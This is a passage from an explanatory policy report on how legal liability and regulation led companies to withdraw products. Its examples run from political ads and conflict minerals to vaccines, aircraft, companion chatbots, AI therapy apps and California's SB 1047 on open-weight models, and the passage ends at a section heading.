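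Meta also refused many adverts that the law probably does not cover. Its ban extends to "social issues", including health, crime, the economy and the environment. The *Columbia Journalism Review* reported that French news outlets had promotions rejected for a gardening story and a piece about Notre-Dame. Some had spent months getting Meta's certificate for political advertisers, thinking it would help them comply. When the ban took effect, Meta's system automatically filtered out certified accounts. The newspaper *La Croix* got its adverts back by giving up its certificate. SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* cites Faktograf, a Croatian fact-checking site, as saying that Meta at first approved none of its adverts. Meta later accepted most of those on Croatian and European politics but still rejected those about Donald Trump.

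It is less clear who gained politically. In Germany, the far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75 percent of political spending on the major platforms before the 2025 election, while the Greens spent about ten times as much. Who Targets Me infers from spending, rather than vote data, that the withdrawal probably helped the AfD in the Saxony-Anhalt state election of September 2026. However, AlgoSoc notes that research finds that political advertising has fairly small effects.

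In Hungary the governing party spent the most on adverts. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) cites journalists at Lakmusz who thought the shutdown did more good than harm because it disrupted that party's paid campaign. The withdrawal seems to have hurt whoever relied most on adverts, and that differed by country.

On the biggest social and search platforms, the law came close to a de facto ban. TikTok had long refused political adverts, and Sifaoui (2025) found in *Political Advertising After the TTPA* that several other platforms had quietly tightened their rules, in some cases beyond the EU. But newspapers, broadcasters and billboard companies could still sell political advertising, and AlgoSoc tracked 65 campaigns in the Dutch election of October 2025, one of them worth €2.4 million. A national party can move its budget to those media fairly easily, but a local candidate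 with a few hundred euros has no close substitute for a Facebook advert shown in one town.

### Conflict minerals

In the EU, the companies required to disclose left the market. An American disclosure rule on minerals mostly harmed Congolese miners further down the supply chain, who had no duty to report.

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform law of July 2010, covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, because armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo were making money from mines that produced them. The law required companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to disclose whether any of these minerals in their products came from Congo or its neighbours. If so, they had to investigate their supply chains and publish what they found. They could still buy from any mine, as long as they reported it.

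For most companies, investigating was the expensive part. A phone maker buys components, not ore, and may be several suppliers away from the smelter, which mixes ore from many mines. To show that a bag of Congolese tin ore had not financed a militia, someone had to trace it from the mine to the smelter. Ore from other continents did not need this tracing, so the cheapest way to comply was to avoid Congo. A smelter that could say it bought nothing from the region saved its customers some of that work. The SEC estimated that initial compliance would cost companies $3 billion to $4 billion.

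Electronics companies had set up a programme to certify smelters, and from April 2011 they expected proof that ore from the region was conflict-free. Eastern Congo had almost no system for providing that proof, so most international buyers stopped purchasing there. This boycott began before the SEC issued its final rule in August 2012 and before companies filed their first reports in 2014.

In *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea (2016) compared infant deaths before and after the policy in villages near the affected mines and elsewhere. They estimated that the probability of an infant dying rose by at least 143 percent near the mines. Their evidence suggested that mothers there were using less health care, as one would expect if families had lost income.

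Other studies looked at violence. An armed group that taxes a mine has some reason to protect the miners, because it loses money if they flee. If that income stops, the group may rob civilians or fight over another source. Parker and Bryan Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, found more looting after the policy, and more fighting in areas that mined gold, which the boycott affected much less than tin because gold is easy to smuggle. *More legislation, more violence?*, by Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt (2018), covered a longer period and estimated that the law increased battles by 44 percent and looting by 51 percent in areas with an average number of gold mines.

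Congo's government also closed the same mines. President Joseph Kabila banned small-scale mining in the three main eastern provinces in September 2010, two months after Dodd-Frank passed, and lifted the ban in March 2011, about three weeks before the electronics companies' deadline. A study that compares the years before and after 2010 therefore measures the combined effect of the ban and the boycott. Comparing villages near the mines with villages further away doesn't separate the two effects either, because both policies affected the same places.

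Researchers can limit their analysis to the period after March 2011, when the ban had ended but the boycott continued. This helps, but families that had used up their savings during the ban would have been poorer in 2012 even if buyers had returned. A major rebellion also broke out in the east that year. And if Kabila imposed the ban partly because of the American law, as some observers believe, some of the ban's harm was also an effect of Dodd-Frank. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable estimates of what the disclosure rule did by itself.

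In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found no empirical evidence that the rule had achieved its aim of reducing violence in eastern Congo. It did find an association between the rule and the spread of violence around small gold mines.

The boycott was never complete. Some buyers, many of them Chinese, took untraced ore at a discount, and other ore left through neighbouring countries. Legal trade recovered where mines joined schemes that sealed and tagged each bag, but the schemes took years to reach some areas. American shoppers could buy the same phones throughout, but for a miner at an untagged pit, the effect in practice was close to a ban on selling to the world's main buyers.

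### Illinois and biometric data

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to get written consent before they collect a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face. An employer with a fingerprint clock can comply by having each worker sign a form. Compliance is much harder for the maker of a doorbell camera that recognises visitors, because a courier who walks up to the door won't have signed a form.

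Illinois's biometric privacy law lets people sue a company that unlawfully collects their data for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they need not show actual harm. In 2023, it ruled in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle that every scan counts as a separate violation. A worker who uses a fingerprint clock four times a day for 250 days makes 1,000 scans, so an employer without a signed consent form could in theory owe $1 million per worker per year. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for up to 9,500 workers, though the court noted that judges could award less.

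In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one award for repeated scans by the same method, which cut the theoretical liability for that worker from $1 million to $1,000.

Several companies have kept face recognition out of the state:

- Google does not offer recognition of familiar faces on its Nest cameras there.
- Sony would not sell its robot dog Aibo, which learns to recognise its owners' faces, to Illinois residents.
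- Amazon's Ring left Illinois out when it launched face recognition for its doorbells in December 2025.

Google and Ring could switch off one feature and keep selling their cameras, but recognising people is a large part of what Aibo does, so Sony withheld the whole product.

Ring's decision came more than a year after the legislature cut the damages, which suggests that damages for every scan were not the only obstacle. At $1,000 per person, a doorbell that scans 200 strangers could still lead to $200,000 in claims, many times what Ring earns from the device. Ring also excluded Texas, where only the attorney general can sue under the biometric law. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over face recognition, so a law that doesn't allow private lawsuits can evidently deter companies too.

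In November 2021 Facebook shut down its automatic photo tagging system worldwide, citing public concern and unclear rules. It had earlier paid $650 million to settle an Illinois case over the system, so the Illinois law was probably one of several causes.

Face recognition remains common in Illinois. Apple sells phones there that unlock by recognising their owner's face, and an Illinois appeals court ruled in 2022 that Apple neither possessed nor collected the face data because it stays on the phone. Employers kept using fingerprint clocks and gave workers consent forms. The law comes close to a de facto ban only on products that identify strangers, who have no practical way to consent.

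### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 imposed requirements that could have driven hiring software out of the city. Since July 2023, an employer that screens candidates with an automated tool has had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with poor results. But the employer has to publish the results, and a rejected candidate could use them in a discrimination lawsuit.

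Most employers avoided this by concluding that the law did not apply to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other criterion. An employer can say that its recruiters weigh the software's score equally with the CV and the interview, and outsiders cannot check whether this is true.

Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports, from fewer than 5 percent of the employers, and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, since an employer without an audit might not use an automated hiring tool, or might have decided that the law did not cover its tool.

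No major supplier seems to have publicly withdrawn a hiring tool from New York because of the law. The fine is $500 for a first violation and at most $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use can count as a separate violation, so the total could grow, but only if someone detected the violations.

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city department in charge of enforcement had received only two complaints between July 2023 and June 2025. When the auditors made test calls to the city's complaints line, 75 percent never reached the right department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

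These figures make New York a poor test of whether audits are too expensive. Most employers never paid for one, and those that ignored the law ran almost no risk. If the city enforced the law strictly and stopped letting employers decide whether it covers them, some might commission audits and others might stop using the software.

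## Liability rules and products taken off the market

New York's fines for using an unaudited hiring tool are small, and employers can look them up in advance. Companies can't look up what they will owe under liability law, because a court decides whether a company must pay, and how much, years after its product hurts someone. Most of the cost of a checklist rule comes before launch, but a company subject to a liability rule may spend nothing before launch and eventually owe more than the product ever earned.

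A company can't know at launch which jury will hear a case, or what judges will count as a defect in a product nobody has sued over before. Most companies therefore buy insurance, which turns an unknown future loss into a yearly premium they can budget for. If no insurer will sell a policy, the company can't budget for liability this way.

### When insurers refuse cover

An insurer can refuse to cover a product even if the expected damages are modest. Suppose it covers 10,000 drivers, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of causing €100,000 of damage. It expects about 100 claims worth €10 million, and the total will almost always be between €7 million and €13 million. Now suppose it covers a product with 10,000 users, and there is a 1 percent chance that a court accepts one theory of harm that lets every user claim €100,000. Expected damages are again €10 million, but the insurer will pay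 either nothing or €1 billion. With €200 million in reserves, it can safely cover the drivers but not the product.

A start-up with few assets might keep selling a product without liability insurance, because it can't lose more than it owns. A large company that did the same could lose its other businesses over one product, and hospitals and retailers may refuse to buy from an uninsured supplier. Losing insurance is therefore most likely to end the supply of minor products made by rich companies, such as vaccines in the 1970s.

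In 1976 the US government planned to vaccinate the whole population against a new strain of swine flu. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, who would not supply the vaccine without insurance, even though they had a guaranteed buyer. Congress ended the standoff in August by making the federal government the defendant in any injury suit. More than 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme in December, after some recipients developed a form of paralysis called Guillain-Barré syndrome. The government eventually paid about $90 million in compensation, or roughly $2 per person vaccinated, so in hindsight a small surcharge would have covered the claims.

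Insurers now have similar worries about AI, since one faulty model can harm millions of users in the same way. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers remove cover for generative AI. No major AI product seems to have left the market for lack of insurance so far.

### Vaccine makers in the 1980s

The best-known case of liability driving out suppliers is the American vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, known as DTP. Parents blamed its whooping cough component for brain damage in their children. The US Supreme Court gave the main numbers in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Plaintiffs filed only nine suits in total against DTP makers from 1978 to 1981, but by the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year. Two of the three domestic manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated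 its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine, though it based that estimate on plaintiffs' demands rather than likely court awards.

One of the two, Connaught, left the market in 1984 because it couldn't get insurance at an acceptable price, and returned the next year once it could. When Lederle then had production problems, federal health officials advised doctors to postpone booster doses so there would be enough vaccine for infants. In 1986 Lederle raised its price from $4.29 to $11.40 a dose and set aside $8 of that for lawsuits. Buyers paid because they had no substitute, so the DTP market shrank but didn't disappear.

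Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in November 1986. Before suing, people who believe a vaccine injured them must apply to a compensation fund, where they don't have to prove fault. A tax on each dose pays for the fund. The law also bars most suits over side effects that a manufacturer could not have avoided. Suits over the DTP vaccine peaked at 255 in 1986 and fell to a handful a year by the late 1990s.

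The recovery is good evidence that lawsuits caused the price rise and the exits of 1984, but it doesn't show that the law brought manufacturers back. Connaught returned before Congress acted, and the fund didn't open until October 1988. Liability also wasn't the main reason so few companies make vaccines. In *Why Are Pharmaceutical Companies Gradually Abandoning Vaccines?* (2005), the paediatrician Paul Offit counted 26 manufacturers in 1967, 17 in 1980 and 5 in 2004. The decline began well before the wave of lawsuits and continued for years after the law ended that wave. Vaccines earn little compared with drugs that patients take every day, and the government buys many of them at a discount.

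### Small aircraft before and after 1994

Private aircraft are a harder case because so much else happened at once. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's figures for American production show the collapse:

| Year | Aircraft shipped (rounded) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 17,800 | Peak |
| 1982 | 4,300 | Recession and very high interest rates |
| 1986 | 1,500 | Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes |
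| 1994 | 930 | Congress limited suits over old aircraft |
| 2000 | 2,800 | Six years after the law |

Aircraft manufacturers blamed lawsuits for the fall in shipments, and the industry's yearly liability costs did rise roughly ninefold, from about $24 million in the late 1970s to about $210 million in the mid-1980s. But about 80 percent of the fall had happened by 1982. Interest rates approaching 20 percent discouraged people from buying planes on credit, and those who still wanted one could choose from thousands of used aircraft from the boom years.

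Manufacturers often said that liability added $100,000 to the price of a new plane. The $210 million in liability costs does come to about that much for each of the roughly 2,000 planes sold in 1985, but spread over the 17,800 sold in 1978 it would have been only about $12,000 each. Much of the money went to claims over planes built decades earlier, which a manufacturer owes whether or not it builds new ones. The $100,000 therefore overstates how much extra liability each new plane created. The old claims do help explain why older manufacturers struggled, since a new competitor had none to pay.

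The General Aviation Revitalization Act of August 1994 barred most suits against the maker of a small aircraft once the aircraft was 18 years old. Cessna had promised to restart production if Congress passed such a law, and it opened a new factory in Kansas in 1996. Cessna would not have built a factory just to make a political point, so this is strong evidence that liability had kept it out of the market.

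The recovery in aircraft shipments is much weaker evidence that liability caused the original collapse. Shipments tripled by 2000 but were still only 16 percent of the 1978 figure, even in a booming economy. Defenders of the liability explanation can reply that the law was only a partial remedy, because a new plane could still prompt lawsuits for its first 18 years. We can't tell from the figures how much of the remaining gap came from those suits and how much from weak demand.

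*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, 2012) compared aircraft on either side of the law's 18-year limit to test whether lawsuits had made flying safer. Once owners could no longer sue the manufacturer, the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 percent, apparently because owners flew less at night, retired old planes and took more precautions. The threat of lawsuits therefore doesn't seem to have prevented accidents in old aircraft. This result may not apply to products whose users have less control over the danger, such as a chatbot that a child talks to.

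### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI, whose users chat with bots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, ended most conversations with teenagers although no law required it to. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families later sued too. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, reported that the company would end "open-ended" chats for users under 18 by 25 November 2025 and introduce a new age-checking system. Teenagers could still use the characters to make stories and videos. The company cited regulators' inquiries as one reason, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it and six other companies at the time.

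Liability and regulatory pressure are plausible causes here because the families were suing over minors' use of a feature, and the company removed that feature for minors. The company also had little to lose, since declared minors held only about a tenth of its American accounts. Rijo's *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026) reports 2.1 million American accounts with a declared age under 18, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) gives a total of 21.6 million American accounts from the company's own records. Some children presumably lied about their age, however.

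Character.AI was losing money on its users anyway. It spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month, according to court documents described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). If teenagers were typical users, ending all their chats would have reduced monthly revenue by at most about $500,000 and monthly computing costs by about $1 million. The margin in the exit condition was therefore already negative, so even a small expected liability was a reason to stop.

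Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company described its business in its own filings as unsustainable even without the legal problems. It had agreed in January to settle five of the families' cases, including Garcia's, but was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August. Its chief executive also mentioned "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", as quoted in CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

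The Character.ai platform may well survive. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a buyer that has bid more than $32 million and plans to keep it running. The sale is subject to a court hearing on 7 and 8 December. Forty attorneys general had asked for protections for children in any sale, according to *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Under the agreed terms, the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18.

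Teenagers could still talk to other companies' chatbots, so the age limit was far from a de facto ban. Meta announced controls that let parents block its AI characters, and in January 2026 paused teenagers' access to those characters while it built a new version. OpenAI does not appear to have closed ChatGPT to teenagers, although it faces more lawsuits than Character.AI did. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October, and *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* (Mills, 2026) reports that Texas sued nine days later. The difference between Meta's response and OpenAI's fits the prediction that large companies give up minor products first, since AI characters are a sideline for Meta and ChatGPT is OpenAI's main product.

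### AB 1064 and the fear of a total ban

Sixteen days before Character.AI announced its age limit, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because it might have kept minors away from chatbots altogether. The bill would have prohibited companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour, including encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, having sexual conversations, and putting agreement with the child above factual accuracy or safety.

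In his veto message, reprinted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), Newsom warned that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He was predicting the bill's practical effect, not describing its text. A coalition of opponents led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, less carefully, wrote that the bill "effectively BANS" under-18s from general-purpose AI.

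The worry about the "not foreseeably capable" test was reasonable. Suppose a chatbot encourages disordered eating in one conversation out of a million, and Californian teenagers have ten million conversations with it each month. Its operator can foresee about ten such conversations a month, so the chatbot fails the test if it is read literally, as would any imperfect language model. The opponents added that a weight-loss tip might be harmless to most teenagers but could encourage disordered eating in one with an eating disorder that the chatbot has no information about. A court might have accepted careful testing as enough, but a company could have found out only by launching its chatbot and being sued.

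The bill's opponents played down a gap in its definition of a companion chatbot. A chatbot met the definition only if it remembered the user's information to personalise conversations, asked unprompted questions about feelings, and kept up a dialogue about personal matters. A company could arguably have avoided the definition by switching off memory for minors, and could then have kept offering them help with homework. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) quotes the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying that it would still have allowed educational tools and other safe uses. The most likely result was therefore a reduced product for teenagers, with a real chance that some cautious companies would have excluded them completely.

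A year after vetoing SB 1047, a bill with liability terms for the largest AI models, Newsom signed SB 243, a milder law on chatbots. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding when users mention suicide, to remind minors that they are talking to a machine, and to prevent sexually explicit material. It also lets injured users sue. A company can write a procedure and show it to a court, but it can't prove that a language model will never say something harmful.

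State legislatures have since become much more active. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills in 2026. In late October, New York enacted broader limits on how companion chatbots may behave with children, according to the Associated Press's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), and Mills reports that California passed an AI child-safety law the same month. These laws are too recent to show whether companies will change their chatbots or exclude children.

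### AI therapy in Illinois

Illinois did ban a product outright. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025, prohibits anyone from providing or advertising therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping notes, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

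The Illinois law is a literal ban, so a company leaving the state to obey it is little evidence of the effect of compliance costs. The app Ash, which markets itself as the first AI designed for therapy, started blocking new users in Illinois almost immediately. AEI, a Washington think tank, points out that the governor also wanted to protect human therapists' jobs, which would make reducing competition from AI part of the law's purpose.

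The ban is narrower than it sounds because it exempts self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy". Earkick, a mental health app, stayed in Illinois and changed its marketing from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care" (Shastri, 2025, *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*). General chatbots such as ChatGPT are often outside the law too, although many people use them for the same purpose. Ash complained about this in its message to blocked users.

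Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* reports that Earkick and another app, Youper, later disappeared from app stores. Neither company gave a reason, and small apps often close, so the disappearances may not be a delayed effect of the bans.

Ash also left the UK in January 2026, six months after launching there. A prohibition caused its exit from the other market, but no British law forbade the app, so the UK case is closer to a de facto ban. Ash left the UK because of regulatory uncertainty. Its maker, Slingshot, had spent months talking to regulators, and its chief executive told users that there was no clear regulatory pathway for such a product.

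Six other states now ban AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026): Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Others, such as Utah, allow them with conditions.

| Rule | Did it forbid the product? | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits against Character.AI | No, they made chats with minors risky | Ended open-ended chats for under-18s |
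| AB 1064 (vetoed) | Only for minors, and only if the chatbot failed a strict test | Never applied |
| SB 243 | No, it added duties and a right to sue | No major withdrawal known |
| Illinois therapy law | Yes, for anything sold as therapy | Ash left; Earkick changed its wording |

### When leaving is the right outcome

Supporters of liability think some of these exits are justified. If a company can't make a profit once it has to pay for the harm it causes, its product may have been doing more harm than good, and was profitable only because victims weren't fully compensated. On this view, a company that stops offering chatbot conversations to children because it would have to compensate their families has made the right decision. A compliance checklist is worse at singling out harmful products because it costs harmless and dangerous ones about the same. Liability also leaves the market open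 to a company that believes it can do better, while the Illinois law offers no way to prove that an app is safe. That matters for Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College whose users, in a trial with human monitoring, had meaningfully fewer symptoms after eight weeks than people who didn't use it.

This argument is strongest when damages match the harm and the company's earnings match the product's value, but often neither is true. A vaccine also protects people who never pay for it, so its maker earns much less than the vaccine is worth and may leave the market even though the benefits far exceed the harm. Conversely, most people who suffer harm never sue, so a company may stay in the market even though its product does more harm than good.

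Whether a manufacturer's exit was justified or overly cautious depends mostly on whether the product caused the harm. The claims that led DTP manufacturers to pull back seem to have been largely over harm the vaccine did not cause. In *De-novo mutations of the sodium channel gene SCN1A in alleged vaccine encephalopathy*, Samuel Berkovic and colleagues (2006) tested 14 patients whose brain damage had been blamed on vaccination and found that 11 had mutations in a gene associated with a severe childhood epilepsy. The vaccine did cause fevers and some seizures, and a gentler version later replaced it.

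Another test is to offer companies insurance at a price equal to the damages they cause on average. This would show whether they leave because of uncertainty or because the harm costs more than the product earns. Congress did roughly this with the vaccine fund. The tax on DTP started at $4.56 a dose, and manufacturers kept selling the vaccine and buyers kept paying for it. Nobody has made AI companies a similar offer, and the premium would be hard to set while courts are still deciding what counts as harm from a conversation.

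Even a justified lawsuit may not protect teenagers if they lose one chatbot and move to a worse one. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing Character.AI, welcomed the age limit but worried about suddenly cutting off children who had become emotionally dependent. Researchers could study the effects of the cutoff because, on 25 November 2025, 17-year-old users were supposed to lose the chats while 18-year-olds kept them. If the company's new owner or a court released the data, comparing the two groups' mental health and use of other chatbots over the following months would show whether the chats had been doing harm.

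## Open-weight models and the dispute over California's SB 1047

Character.AI could end teenagers' conversations on a date it chose because every conversation ran on computers it controlled. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (or "weights") for anyone to download, run and modify. After that, the maker can't recall the copies, see how people use them or fix their faults.

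Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so a rule can't make a company withdraw an open model in the ordinary sense. It can only affect whether the company publishes the next one. Uncertainty delays irreversible decisions most. A company that runs a model on its own servers can launch it, watch what happens and switch it off if a court rules against it, but one that has published the weights may have to answer for what strangers build with them years later.

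The developer also has little income to set against that risk because downloads are usually free, and companies withdraw products that earn them nothing first. Meta gave away its Llama language models for the indirect benefits. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* quotes Mark Zuckerberg's argument that Meta had saved billions by sharing its data centre designs, because suppliers then standardised on them. Such benefits are real but hard to weigh against a lawsuit over someone else's version of the model.

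### Licences that leave out Europe

In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama model, which could handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to RightsTech's *Meta won’t release its multimodal Llama AI model in the EU* (2024). When Meta released Llama 3.2 that September, its *Use Policy* withheld licence rights to the multimodal models from people domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Durner, in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, noted that Meta had also blocked EU downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

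The restriction doesn't apply to people who use a finished product containing the model. A start-up in Paris therefore couldn't build on Llama's image features, but an American rival could, and could sell the result to Parisians. Meta also lets EU residents use the models when working for a company based outside the EU, though not for their own projects. The clause hurt European developers much more than European consumers. Meta repeated it for Llama 4 in 2025, and because both of the Llama 4 models it released were multimodal, European developers couldn't use either.

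The Chinese company Tencent went further by stating at the top of its licence for Hunyuan 3D 2.0, which generates three-dimensional objects, that the licence does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea (Tencent, 2025). Tencent had used the same sentence for a video model in December 2024 and used it again for an image model in September 2025.

The AI Act probably explains little of this. Axios reported in 2024 that Meta's difficulty was with training on Europeans' data under the GDPR. Tencent's opening sentence gives no reason, but the UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, and South Korea's parliament passed its own AI law three weeks after the date on Tencent's video licence. The EU, the UK and South Korea all have strict data protection laws. But a 3D object generator should raise few privacy problems, so Tencent may be reusing the same cautious template.

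The AI Act regulates open models less strictly than closed ones. A provider that publishes a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to write the technical documentation that other providers must prepare for regulators and for companies building on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model with 3.8 × 10²⁵.

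Llama's licence would probably fail the test anyway, because it withholds rights from some users. So the exemption helps small developers with permissive licences but does almost nothing for the companies that excluded Europe. It also does not change the GDPR. Some scholars think the exemption is already too generous. Atkinson (2025), for example, argues that open models should meet the same standards as closed ones, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research.

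Neither company's exclusion amounted to a de facto ban, because Mistral and the Chinese company Alibaba published multimodal models in 2024 under licences that allowed Europeans to use them.

### Which models SB 1047 covered

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill aimed to stop very large AI models from causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Within days, *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, a policy analyst's post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicted that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models".

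Wiener amended the bill repeatedly over the next six months, and the two sides often argued about different versions. The table compares the April version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the text the California Legislature passed in August.

| Provision | April 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations, or expected to perform as well as such a model did in 2024 | Over 10²⁶ training operations costing over $100m |
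| Before training | Full duties, unless the developer could rule out hazardous capabilities in advance | A written safety protocol for every covered model |
| Shutdown | All copies in the possession of "a person" | Copies that the developer controls |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| False statements | Perjury | No new criminal liability |
| Fines | Up to 10% of development cost, 30% for repeat violations | Same percentages of computing cost, and only after harm or an imminent threat |

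The April definition gave open-source developers good reason to worry. Developers get more performance out of each operation every year. If efficiency doubled annually, a model trained with a quarter of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶, and the bill would cover it. Universities and small companies would eventually have trained covered models without spending any more. In June Wiener deleted the performance test and added the $100 million minimum, which regulators could not change.

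The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) still objected, writing to Wiener in August that many start-ups had raised well over $100 million to train models, and that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The second claim was wrong, because by then the duties applied only to a "developer", meaning someone who had trained a covered model or had used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune one (train it further on new data). That much computing cost roughly $30 million at 2024 prices, far more than a typical start-up would spend on adapting a model.

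a16z was right, however, that the fine-tuning threshold had no minimum in dollars, so falling computing prices would have brought smaller firms within reach. Wiener fixed this two weeks later. According to Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, nobody who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have any obligations.

No open model at the time was large enough for the bill to cover. Training Llama 3.1 had taken 38 percent of the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But a16z cited an estimate that training computation was growing 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate Meta would have passed the threshold in about eight months. In practice, the question was therefore whether Meta would publish its next large model.

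### Safety assurances and the "kill switch"

The California Chamber of Commerce thought the bill would stop companies from training large models at all. The Chamber argued that developers would have to show a model was safe before training it, but could only show this by testing the trained model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes the Chamber's conclusion that the bill put developers in "a perpetual catch-22".

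This misread the bill, because the early safety finding was optional by April. A developer who made the finding was exempt from the other duties, and one who couldn't could still train the model after setting up security measures, a shutdown procedure and a safety protocol. But the exemption mattered more for open models, because their developers could not shut down copies they had given away. To qualify, a developer had to rule out hazardous capabilities even after outside experts had modified the model, or show that it was weaker than a model already known to be safe. Under those terms, developers could have built open models less capable than the leading ones but would have struggled to build more capable ones.

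The committee abolished the exemption in June, which removed the catch-22 but extended the paperwork to every covered model. In August Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. Developers also no longer had to specify their tests before training and only had to record them before release.

The change to a reasonable care standard answered part of an objection from Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI lab Answer.AI. His *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* compared a model to a word processor, whose maker can't ensure that nobody ever misuses it, and argued that holding the maker liable would leave such tools to "big businesses with well funded legal teams". Under reasonable care, a maker doesn't have to guarantee that its model won't be misused, but it does have to judge how much testing is enough, and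 companies with large legal departments are better placed to do that.

Howard wanted to regulate the systems that people use, not the models inside them. Publishing weights would then have created no duties until someone built a product with them. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) later added that a legislative committee had told him the original definitions were meant to work this way. Wiener's bill nonetheless kept its duties on the people who trained models.

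The shutdown duty caused the most alarm. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, argued that a compulsory "kill switch" would be a de facto ban on open-source AI. This fear was reasonable under the April text, which defined a full shutdown as stopping every copy and derivative on all computers in the possession of "a person", without specifying whom. If it meant any person, no developer of an open model could comply.

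In June the committee limited the shutdown duty to derivatives that the developer controlled, and declared that "the open source community can rest easy". But the amended wording still listed "a covered model" without that limit. The final text added it, referring to "a covered model controlled by a developer". A company could then have complied by being able to shut down models on its own servers, even though copies of an open-weight model such as Llama would have kept running on other people's servers.

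The bill still left an indirect route to a shutdown, because it required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, including machines the customer used only to run one. This could have interrupted a big start-up's service, but not a copy on a university's own computers. Opponents who still called the bill a kill switch for open source in late August were describing an earlier version.

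### Answering for other people's versions

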